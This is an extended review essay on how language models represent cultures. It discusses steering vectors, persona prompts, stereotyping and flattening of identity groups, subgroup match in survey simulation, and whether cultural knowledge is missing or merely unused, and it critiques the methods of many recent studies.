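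Steering kept most of the variety in every language. The paper's appendix gives 0.297 instead of 0.339 for English with the country named, which would make the benefit in English much smaller. Steered answers were less stereotyped in four languages and more stereotyped in French, but the margins of error are wide, and only the English difference clearly exceeds them. GPT-4o rated the steered answers more faithful in every language except Turkish.

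Veselovsky and colleagues think steering keeps variety because it interferes less. A sentence in the prompt affects all of the model's processing, including how it reads the request, while the steering vector affects only the new tokens, from a fairly late layer onward. Their samples fit this explanation, since steered answers kept the format of the unsteered ones and changed the local content.

However, steering also led the model to choose the local answer less often than naming the country did. The next table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer, and how much of the improvement from naming the country steering kept.

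| Questions | Language alone | Country named | Steered | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100% | 79.7% | 65% |
| Names | 60.7% | 90.9% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 78.6% | 60.6% | 21% |
| CulturalBench (customs and practices) | 75.2% | 86.0% | 76.9% | 16% |

Steering helped most with questions about where people live and what their names are, and did little for questions about customs. When each of the five answer options came from a different country, steering toward France raised the share of French answers only from 23% to 31%, while naming France raised it to 86%.

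The vector can also produce traditions from elsewhere in the target country's region. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, steering toward Turkey produced the *dabke*, which the model described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steering toward Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

Some of the variety may therefore have survived because steering changed the answers less. A fairer test would weaken the prompt or strengthen the vector until both made the answers equally local, then compare variety and stereotyping.

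### Closer to the survey, but more of a caricature

A cultural prompt can bring a model's answer closer to a country's survey results while making its portrayal of the country worse. This happens most simply when the model gives stereotyped reasons for its answer, because the survey score depends only on the option it chooses.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* asked an Anthropic model in 2023 how someone from Turkey would answer a question about free speech. The model answered that the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, as did 57% of Turkish survey respondents. It said this was partly because Turks commonly defer to authority and accept "government overreach". The answer would count as a success when scored against the survey, which asked people for their opinions but not their reasons.

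The answer a model chooses can also be a caricature. By default, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable only 0.8% of the time. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, it did so 73.9% of the time. It justified this answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. About 31% of real Russians called it unacceptable, the same as among Americans, and 42% called it acceptable. Yet across all the questions, naming Russia made the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

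Even without an error this large, a prompt can improve a model's score while distorting its picture of a culture. In hypothetical country A, 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. In country B, the shares are reversed. By default, a model always answers no, which disagrees with 60% of people in A and 40% in B, or 50% on average. When the prompt names the country, the model always answers yes for A and no for B, which disagrees with 40% of people in each. The prompt has reduced average disagreement by a fifth, but the model's answers now differ by 100 percentage points between the two countries, while people's actual answers differ by only 20.

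Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this kind of exaggeration directly. They calculate how far each country's spread of answers lies from the average spread across countries, first for simulated people and then for real ones:

divergence preserved = average distance among simulated countries / average distance among real countries

Chae and colleagues used four open models, including two Qwen3.5 models from 2026, to simulate 300 respondents per country answering questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the personas named only the country, the differences between simulated countries were 184% to 501% as large as those between the real ones. The larger Qwen model did no better overall than the smaller one.

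Ordinary survey scores would hardly have shown the problem. When the researchers took real human answers and increased each country's difference from the average by half, the measure rose to between 231% and 254%, but the added error was at most 4% of the simulated respondents' typical error.

These results may not conflict with the earlier finding in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that models make countries too similar. That study compared average ratings, while Chae and colleagues compare full distributions of answers with a measure that ignores the order of the options. If every simulated Egyptian answers 6 and every simulated Dutch person answers 7, the averages are close but the two groups have no answer in common. The 501% figure may therefore come largely from a loss of variety within each country, and it doesn't show that the averages are far apart.

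More detailed personas had the opposite problem. When Chae and colleagues gave the simulated people beliefs, personalities and lifestyles, the result fell to between 14% and 59%. These personas still usually had the best survey scores. The software had drawn the added traits without regard to country, which probably made the countries more alike.

### What people say matters about their own culture

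A model can also produce a caricature by giving most space to things that local people consider minor. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, tested this in nine countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. A survey asked residents which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their culture, and a model sorted the replies into 11 categories. On average, architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the mentions, customs 14%, food 7% and fashion 1.5%.

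The researchers then collected 425 answers about each country from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and recorded which categories each answer mentioned. The models' answers covered the categories much more evenly than people's did. GPT-4o's and Claude's answers also matched people's priorities less well for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini's showed no clear trend.

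MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compare this with a tourist's view of a country, but their method could produce much the same pattern without that bias. Survey respondents were asked what matters most and often answered in a few words. The models responded to varied requests, such as travel questions, and a long answer can mention most of the categories once. Because each category was scored only as present or absent, such answers make the models appear to give the categories similar weight. The word "artifacts" in the survey may also have led people to think of buildings and monuments.

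In the paper, the three models' errors correlate at about 0.97, which the researchers attribute to a shared bias in how developers train them. An error here is the model's share of mentions for a category minus the human share. If all three models spread their mentions fairly evenly, subtracting the same uneven human shares from each will give nearly identical errors, whatever the cause. The models' profiles are evidently alike, but the high correlation is weaker evidence of a shared training bias than it appears.

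The survey replies give a reason not to treat every emblem as a caricature. One French participant answered with the baguette, the beret and snails. If a model had given the same answer, a judge could easily have marked it as stereotyped.

### Did the user ask for a generalisation?

Someone who asks for the view of "an average person from Russia" should expect a generalisation. A model that never generalised would be useless for predicting survey answers, and it couldn't tell the traveller in Tehran that guests usually decline food at first.

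This is a good defence of generalising only when the generalisation is accurate and relevant. The answer about Russian sexual morality was relevant but wrong, even about the average. Many Iranian families may have a samovar, but that is irrelevant to buying a laptop. The defence is also weaker for a user-country prompt, because someone who writes "I live in Turkey" and asks for a story about a kite is giving some background, not asking for a portrait of Turkey.

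An explicit instruction to avoid stereotypes seems to help. *StereoTales* (2026) tested three system prompts on 23 models with 3,555 story requests. One had no instruction about fairness, one asked for "fairness and objectivity", and one told the model not to propagate or rely on stereotypes. The general request made almost no difference, but the explicit prohibition reduced the number of harmful associations in the stories across models from different developers.

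The prohibition also reduced the total number of associations, but that count doesn't show whether the stories kept their local detail. A model could satisfy the prohibition by removing the samovar, the exchange rate and everything else that made a story Iranian. In a better test, people from the country would also judge whether the story still felt local to them.

A model can also replace a cliché with its opposite. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky found that GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. They suspect that efforts to reduce bias caused this. Praising a woman's independence still draws attention to her gender if nobody would mention a man's.

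Retrieved text can also undo some of the benefit. In tests by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, web search made Gemini choose stereotyped nationalities more often. *CoMPosT* advises using specific topics, which is easier to do and requires no warning about stereotypes. For example, asking how to accept a second helping at dinner in Iran leaves the model less room for stereotyped details, such as samovars, than asking what dinner in Iran is like.

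## Which members of a culture does a prompted model resemble?

Prompted models tend to resemble a country's younger adults and its larger ethnic groups. Their answers are also closer to what people think their community believes than to what those people believe themselves. A good match with the national average can hide this, because almost nobody may hold the average view. Suppose half of a country's adults rate the acceptability of divorce at 2 out of 10 and the other half rate it at 8. A model that answers 5 matches the national average exactly, but its answer is 3 points away from every adult's.

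### How much do people in one country differ?

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines divisions within Singapore using the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people there. The researchers grouped people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, and found each group's most common answer to 214 questions. One question asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor. Men and women aged 25–34 most often answered 5 out of 10, while those over 65 most often answered 10.

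Their score for disagreement between groups is

modal diversity = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*) / log₂(number of groups or of answer options, whichever is smaller)

where *p*(*m*) is the share of groups whose most common answer is *m*. On the tax question, six of the 12 groups defined by sex and age favoured 7, and two groups each favoured 5, 8 and 10. The score is 1.79 / 3.32 = 0.54, where 0 would mean that every group had the same favourite. Religious questions were the most divisive, with an average of 0.318, and questions about trust and social ties were the least, with 0.084. On 49 of the 214 questions, all the groups shared one most common answer.

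Yao and colleagues compared differences within cultures with differences between them. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with more than 700 participants according to the paper's abstract and 924 according to its tables. They recruited across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups, but did not try to match each population's exact make-up. Participants filled in two value questionnaires. They then chose dilemmas they considered realistic and culturally important, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote an answer. This produced 6,402 records covering 4,219 different questions.

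One questionnaire measures the ten basic values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Yao and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each value, then subtracted the person's average across all ten. The result shows which values someone puts above the others, even if they tend to agree with everything. The distance between two groups is the average difference across the ten values:

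distance = (1/10) Σ |group A's score on value *j* − group B's score on value *j*|

On answers coded from 0 to 5, the average distance was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. The within-culture figure is probably somewhat inflated because small groups have noisier averages. All four cultures are Asian and three share a Confucian history, so comparing Japan with Nigeria, for example, might give a much larger figure than 0.354. But estimates based on one demographic group were further from the full sample than estimates based on random participants, so surveying only young people in Seoul could give a misleading picture of South Korea.

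### Whom do simulated people resemble?

Yao and colleagues then gave the questionnaires and dilemmas to recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and to models built for Japanese, Korean and Southeast Asian users. In three separate system prompts, they asked for the model's default judgment, for the values and norms widely shared in the target culture today, and for one participant's own view, given that person's demographic profile.

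Both role-play prompts brought the models' questionnaire answers closer to people's, but random subsets of real participants still matched the full sample much better. The prompts did not consistently help on the open-ended dilemmas. This is further evidence that an improvement on a questionnaire may not carry over to advice.

The simulated people also varied less from one demographic profile to another than the real groups did. The method may explain part of this difference. The researchers generated one answer per profile at a low temperature, which suppresses random variation, while small human groups also differ from one another by chance.

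The models matched adults aged 18–44 better than those aged 45 and over. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than members of smaller groups, such as Eurasians. Noise could again contribute, since averages from few participants are less reliable and tend to look further from any model. When the prompt named only the culture, the best-matched groups differed between countries and, for some traits, between models. A model told to answer as a Japanese person will therefore resemble some groups of Japanese people more than others, and a developer can't tell which without checking.

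### Personal views and perceived community views

Participants in Re³Culture answered every question twice, once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected. When asked whether a person should keep in the background and avoid the spotlight, one Singaporean ranked modesty and restraint in public first for the community. The same participant's personal answer ranked rewarding competence and achievement first and did not include modesty.

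In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulated profiles were closer to perceived community views than to personal views. This is reasonable when the prompt asks for widely shared values, but the imbalance remained even when the prompt supplied an individual's profile and asked for a personal view.

Yao and colleagues point out that perceived views can favour highly visible norms and lag behind changes in what people privately think. If most people in a town have stopped minding divorce but assume that their neighbours still object, a model can describe the perceived norm accurately and still be wrong about what most residents think. The right target depends on the purpose. The traveller in Tehran mainly needs to know what the hosts will expect, so perceived norms are useful. Someone simulating the World Values Survey needs personal views, because most of its questions are about those.

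### Does adding ethnicity, age or religion help?

One response to these problems is to describe the person in more detail. Tan and colleagues tested this with prompts that used the words "You are a typical Singaporean who is" followed by traits such as Chinese and Buddhist. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the group's most common answer 57.4% of the time across 48 groups, while seven small open models averaged 45.0%.

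These scores are less impressive than they may appear, because a model could do fairly well without knowing anything about the groups. A model that always gave Singapore's most common answer would get all 49 unanimous questions right and probably many of the others. Comparing each model with this strategy would show how much the group labels contribute.

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned the seven open models on the most common answers of 50 other groups. Average accuracy on the 48 unseen groups rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, and Sailor2-8B, a Southeast Asian model, rose from 35.6% to 72.0%. The unseen groups were new combinations of traits, such as ethnicity with religion, but the 214 questions were the same as in training, so the models could have gained a lot by learning how Singaporeans in general answer them. A judge model preferred the values in their open-ended answers to those in GPT-4.1's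 only 2.2 percentage points more often than before training, and several of the changes in individual models were not statistically significant.

The table shows how the training affected the error for five of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models. The error is the distance between a model's answer and the group's most common answer, as a fraction of the scale.

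| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35–44 | 38.1% | 56.9% | 0.311 | 0.199 |
| Malay, 55–64 | 39.7% | 55.2% | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Indian, 35–44 | 40.7% | 60.7% | 0.307 | 0.182 |
| Chinese, 25–34 | 48.5% | 67.7% | 0.239 | 0.145 |
| Chinese, 16–24 | 48.9% | 65.3% | 0.232 | 0.155 |

Before training, the models did best with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Training helped every group, but older Malays, who started with the second-lowest accuracy, gained the least. The youngest Chinese group also gained relatively little, so the groups that started ahead did not always gain the most.

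Tan and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the gap between groups in accuracy but widened it in the size of errors. The second finding depends on their relative measure, which divides the gap between the highest and lowest error by the highest error. Among the 13 groups, that gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, but it grew from 26% to 33% of the highest error because errors had fallen for everyone. Older Malays were still the worst served, but their answers had become more accurate.

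### When naming a group makes the match worse

A demographic label can also move a model's answers away from those of the group it names. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tests this with ratings from 971 people, who rated emails for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. The people differ by gender, age, race and education, but not by country, and all the tasks are in English. The study compares the probability a model gives to each of five ratings with the group's actual ratings, and scores their similarity from 0 (the greatest possible difference) to 1 (a perfect match).

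With no profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile had almost no average effect on the 12 instruction-tuned models (those trained to act as assistants), but it improved the match with white people and men and worsened it with Black people, Asian people and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step further from the group's real ones. Larger models were no easier to steer toward a group.

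Profiles improved the match with people who had a high-school education and worsened it with people who had graduate degrees, which doesn't fit the study's description of profiles as helping majority groups and hurting minorities. The harm also depended on the task, and no minority profile worsened the match on politeness.

The size of the shifts suggests that the models exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average for offensiveness was 0.052 above the overall mean, while the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's average was only 0.003 above the mean, yet the profile for women raised the ratings by 0.039. A worse match alone would be weaker evidence of a stereotype, because higher ratings generally took these models further from people's ratings, and even a shift of the right size could have worsened the match.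 The result for women is more convincing because there was almost no real difference to reproduce.

The groups that models predict worst also vary by country. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) tested how well older models predicted individual votes and views on abortion in Chile and the United States. GPT-4 predicted 85% of the American presidential votes correctly but only 62% of the Chilean ones. A conventional statistical model, fitted to the same data it was predicting, reached 92% and 90%, so the gap probably isn't due to Chileans being less predictable. The language models' accuracy varied mostly with political identity and race in the United States, and with gender, education and religion in Chile. A developer who checks for bias using only American categories could miss the Chileans a model represents worst.

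### Is flattening built into language models?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that these problems follow from how developers train language models. Online text rarely records its author's identity, and when a text mentions blindness, a sighted person may well have written it. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore write what a sighted person imagines a blind person would say. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. When they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, it wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

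They argue that models flatten groups, losing the variety among their members, because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text and so discourages less common views. They also object that prompting by identity essentialises people, because it treats a demographic label as a fixed explanation of what someone thinks.

To test these claims, researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers compared both groups' written answers with those of four models from 2023, using several measures of similarity and variety.

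Misportrayal depended on the group and the question. When the models were asked what it is like to be a member of a group, their answers for white, non-binary and visually impaired people were closer on most measures to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. On political questions, this was true for non-binary and visually impaired people but not for white people. The models did not show this pattern when they judged whether a message was toxic. Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do.

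Flattening, where a model's answers vary less than people's, was much more consistent and appeared in all four models on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models trained in the same way would not easily overcome these limits. Yao and colleagues' findings largely support this prediction for flattening, since their simulated people still varied too little, but support it less for misportrayal. The perceived community views that models matched so well came from community members, so they are not an outsider's imitation, though they may contain stereotypes.

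The proposed cause of flattening is harder to defend. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is

loss = −Σ *q* log *p*

where *q* is how often each continuation occurs in the text and *p* is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. If 60% of texts on divorce approve of it and 40% disapprove, a model that reproduces this split has a loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.98. Training on text therefore gives a model a reason to keep minority views in proportion to how often people write them down. Views held by people who write little online will still be too rare.

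Later training to act as an assistant is a more likely cause of the flattening. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the evenness of the models' ratings averaged 0.92 before this training and 0.27 after it, where 1 means equal probability for every rating and 0 means complete certainty. In the models without this training, profiles also improved the match with every group. These results suggest that learning from text does not inevitably cause flattening. Those models are not necessarily good simulators, though, because ratings spread almost evenly can be just as unrealistic as ratings that never vary.

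Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that link people's identities to what they say. Tan and colleagues trained models on a simple form of such data, which improved multiple-choice answers far more than open-ended ones. But they used only each group's most common answer, so a model learns one view for Malay women and nothing about those who disagree. They acknowledge that this may silence minorities within a group.

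Some prompts can reduce the problem. For Black men and women, using a name instead of a racial label usually brought the answers closer to those of real members of these groups, though not with every model. When the aim is only to collect a wide range of reactions, as in an early product test, demographic labels may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety by giving models random personal details, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal.

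### Personas built from people's measured values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) replaces the imagined average citizen with many simulated people, each based on a real survey respondent. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a respondent from the target country's World Values Survey sample.
2. Turn that person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into sentences beginning with "You". A language model writes these sentences in advance, one for each possible answer.
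3. Put the sentences in a prompt, ask a different survey question and record the probability the model gives to each option.
4. Repeat this for many respondents and average the probabilities.
5. Adjust the spread of the answers without changing their average.

The sentences need careful wording because a model can easily infer from someone's opposition to homosexuality that they are conservative in general, when they may hold liberal views on taxes or the army. The researchers therefore asked for sentences that discourage such inferences, and these gave more accurate predictions than sentences written without this precaution.

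The last step is necessary because the simulated answers are still too alike. Raising the temperature *T* spreads the probabilities out, but it also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. The method corrects this with a second factor:

new probability of option *k* ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × e^(β*r*ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the option's number on the scale, and the software sets β so that the average doesn't change. The table shows an invented example in which a model rates the importance of religion from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important").

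| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 16.0% | 81.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.88 |
| Temperature raised to 2 | 26.0% | 58.4% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 1.96 |
| With the correction | 29.6% | 57.7% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 1.88 |

The researchers tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, on 35 other questions from the survey. Nine of the ten populations, including Japan, Jordan, Ghana and Sweden, were at the extremes of the cultural map, and the tenth was Britain. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted average answers better than a country prompt or personas based on demographics. Gains were largest for countries poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. A fairly small number of personas gave much of the benefit, and the final adjustment brought the spread of the models' answers much closer to the spread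 of people's answers.

These personas take their traits from the country's own people, in roughly the combinations and proportions found there, unlike the detailed personas that Chae and colleagues tested. With these personas, adding the country's name improved the predictions only modestly.

The method's main weakness is that it requires individual survey answers from the population it simulates, so it can't be used for a country or minority that the survey missed. Since the survey already provides answers to its own questions, the method's practical use is to predict answers to new ones. But the test questions came from the same survey, and some were closely related to the ten used to build the personas. For instance, a person's view on the importance of God is a strong clue to how often they attend religious services. Comparing the method with a simple statistical model that predicts from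 the same ten answers would show how much the language model adds.

Researchers can invent value profiles instead of surveying people, but they then lose track of how common each profile is. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, generated one persona for each of 93,312 combinations of ten value settings. The personas covered a much wider area of the cultural map than countries do, as one would expect of individuals. But each combination appears once, regardless of how many people, if any, hold those values. The model that wrote the biographies also set the personas' demographics, concentrating their ages between 30 and 49, putting 21% of them in education and academia, and placing them most often in the United States.

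### From someone's values to their decisions

Even an accurate value profile may poorly predict what a person would do. Yao and colleagues compared each participant's questionnaire with how the same person ranked values in the dilemmas. If someone put honesty above harmony in a dilemma, for example, the researchers checked whether the questionnaire put the corresponding broad values in the same order. The orders matched only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

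People's priorities depended heavily on the subject. Across the four cultures, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). They gave self-direction far more weight in dilemmas about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115), so a single ranking of values can't fit both kinds of dilemma.

The 53% figure may understate the true relationship. The questionnaire uses only 21 items to measure ten values, and a language model sorted the values participants named into those ten. Mistakes at either stage would push the result toward chance. The questionnaires did contain some information, since participants' own profiles predicted their choices better than the profiles of people with very different values did.

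This is still a serious limitation for a persona based on survey answers. A model could correctly describe the traveller's hosts in Tehran as valuing both tradition and kindness to strangers, and still fail to predict whether they would expect a foreign guest to refuse the first offer of food. Evidence of what such hosts have done at similar dinners would be more useful than a more detailed account of their values.

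## Can a prompt supply what training left out?

Retrieved text can supply what training left out if the model applies it correctly, but a persona prompt can't. Which method can help therefore depends on why the model failed.

### Absent, unused and misapplied knowledge

If an assistant tells the traveller in Tehran to accept the first offer of food, the bad advice could have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. The model may never have learned that guests usually decline at first. It may have learned this but left it out because nothing in the question brought it up. Or the norm may have been in its prompt, but the model wrongly treated it as not applying to foreigners.

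| Failure | What would identify it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model can't state or recognise the norm however it is asked, but answers correctly once the norm is in the prompt | Retrieval or retraining |
| Unused | The model states the norm when asked about it directly, but leaves it out of its advice | Naming the country, a more specific question, reasoning before the answer, activation steering |
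| Misapplied | The exact norm is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong | A more capable model, or norms that state their conditions |

Retrieval probably supplied facts that the models lacked in LatamQA and the Ethiopian questions, while the explicit–implicit localization gap occurs because models don't use knowledge they already have. NormAd shows that models can also misapply knowledge, since even the best ones misjudged some stories when given the exact norm.

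Absence is the hardest of these to establish, because a model that answers one question wrongly may still have the knowledge and show it when asked a different question. Searching the training text helps, but few developers publish it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did this for OLMo-7B, an open model. They had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality was probably eating or wearing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. They then checked whether the training documents linked each dish or garment to that culture much more strongly than to others.

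The model produced no food with such a link for 13 cultures, and no such clothing for 65. Instead, it named generic items such as T-shirts, or items from a better-documented culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. It generally produced more linked foods for cultures that appeared in more training documents. Even so, a missing item doesn't prove that the model never learned it, because a garment counted only if the model happened to mention it.

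### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

Newer models have stored much more than they readily produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. It counted as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article. For example, two questions were about where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were about which band played its first gig at that club.

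GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited, but recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models like these couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they hadn't stored.

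A model may therefore have learned a little-known custom that it never mentions. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers probably make sure their models train on it, and many customs have no Wikipedia article.

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, came closer to everyday culture. They had 108 people from across India check 540 stories by six models, and the checkers found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, including errors of language and logic. The researchers then turned the errors into 1,683 questions. In one story, a wedding feast in Odisha included *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish, so they wrote a question about which of three local dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts.

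On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. The results were similar when each model answered only the questions based on its own mistakes. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to come from knowledge the models had but didn't use. The questions also helped the models, though. Asking which dish doesn't belong at a wedding reveals that one of them doesn't, and 43% of the English questions were multiple choice or true/false, which a model could get right by guessing.

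*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a study of Igbo culture in Nigeria, suggests much larger gaps. The study used 296 questions written from community sources and asked each one with and without answer options. On the 59 questions for which a linguist scored the written answers, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

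Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models lack the knowledge and that answer options let them succeed by matching patterns. Calderon and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar gap. When a model recognises an answer it can't produce, they take this as a sign that it has stored the fact. The choice between these readings depends on how easily someone who knows nothing about the culture could reject the wrong options. One wrong option for an Igbo proverb about sharing recommends equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", wording that is unlikely in a proverb from any culture. If many options are like this, Uzor and colleagues are probably right about most of the models.

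Gemini is an exception. Its score for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 out of 2 when the questions were in English to 0.78 when everything was in Igbo, so it must have stored some knowledge that the English questions didn't bring out. These scores all come from one linguist, and the models are mostly from 2024.

### Steering toward 22 countries

If a model has knowledge that a prompt leaves unused, changing the model's internal state directly might bring it out. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable theme, such as olive oil or British politics, which makes it easier to interpret than a single neuron.

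The method works as follows:

1. Collect about 200 statements on each country's culture, half from CANDLE and half written by GPT-4.1.
2. Run the model on every statement and record each feature's strongest activation.
3. Calculate how much each feature's activation *A* reveals about the country *C*, using mutual information, and keep the most informative features:

   I(*A*; *C*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*) log [*p*(*a*, *c*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*c*))]

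4. Average the kept features for the target country and subtract their average for the other countries.
5. Use the autoencoder to turn this difference into a steering vector, and add a multiple of it to the model's internal state while it writes, as Veselovsky and colleagues did with theirs.

A feature that is equally active for every country has zero mutual information, so the method drops it. The paper illustrates the fourth step with a toy example of three countries:

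| | Rice | Baseball | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's average | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| United States' average | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| United Kingdom's average | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Japan minus the average of the others | 4.67 | −2.17 | −0.83 |

Steering toward Japan would make tea less likely to come up, even though the Japanese statements mention it, because the British statements mention it more. The method therefore favours what is distinctive about a country over what is common there, which may be one reason steered text contains rarer details.

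Khanuja and colleagues tested the method on the open-ended requests that Veselovsky and colleagues had used, such as the story about a boy and his kite. Two judge models compared steered text that named no country with unsteered text from a prompt saying, for example, "I am from Thailand". Disagreements between the judges counted as ties. With Gemma 2 9B, the steered text won 48% of comparisons and lost 24% on faithfulness to the culture, and won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of its cultural content. Text produced with both the prompt and the vector won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against text from the prompt alone.

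The vector only changes how active certain themes are, so the particular Thai dishes and customs in the steered text must come from the model's parameters. The prompt alone had evidently not elicited all of them.

However, "I am from Thailand" is a weak baseline because it doesn't ask for local content. A request for lesser-known details of Thai life might have worked as well as the vector. The researchers also chose each country's steering strength by looking for the lowest value that beat the prompt's cultural score. They don't mention using a separate set of requests to make this choice, so the comparison probably favoured steering.

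Using judge models is a further weakness. When Uzor and colleagues compared a judge model with their linguist, the two agreed closely on language quality, but the judge rated cultural accuracy much too highly. Such a judge could easily rate an invented custom as both faithful and rare.

The results also can't show that models represent every culture, because Khanuja and colleagues included only countries with at least 500 statements in CANDLE. That left 22, counting England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately. None are in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, and Iran is missing. Even among these well-documented countries, the benefit varied. Steering toward Thailand won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons and lost three, while steering toward Egypt won five and lost 11. Egypt's result improved to 13 wins and five losses when the prompt also named the country, and the researchers don't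 know why.

For Russia, wins and losses were equal. The features most specific to Russia were mainly about sanctions and international relations, not food or family life. Steering can make a model's existing picture of a country more prominent, but it can't correct that picture if it is lopsided.

### Getting a model to write down what it knows

A simpler way to find knowledge that a model has but doesn't use is to ask for it. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. Each statement linked two actions, such as "if someone buys groceries, they will want to cook". The model then filled in the steps between the two actions and continued from the last one. After three rounds, with duplicates removed, they had about 54,000 statements, many of which formed longer chains.

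Two native evaluators per country checked a sample. The table shows the percentage of statements they considered specific to the country.

| Country | Written in English | Written in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8% | 59.1% |
| Japan | 72.7% | 55.9% |
| Egypt | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| Indonesia | 40.0% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's poor result in Arabic can't be due to a lack of knowledge about Egypt, because it produced far more specific statements in English. Gemini, by contrast, did better on Igbo culture in the local language. Asking in a second language is therefore an easy check to make before concluding that a model lacks knowledge.

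Adding such statements back to the prompt could help show whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. If a model answers better after reading statements it wrote itself, it already had the knowledge. If only statements from another source help, it probably didn't. But Tonga and colleagues gave smaller models statements written by GPT-4o, so any improvement could have come from either a reminder or new information.

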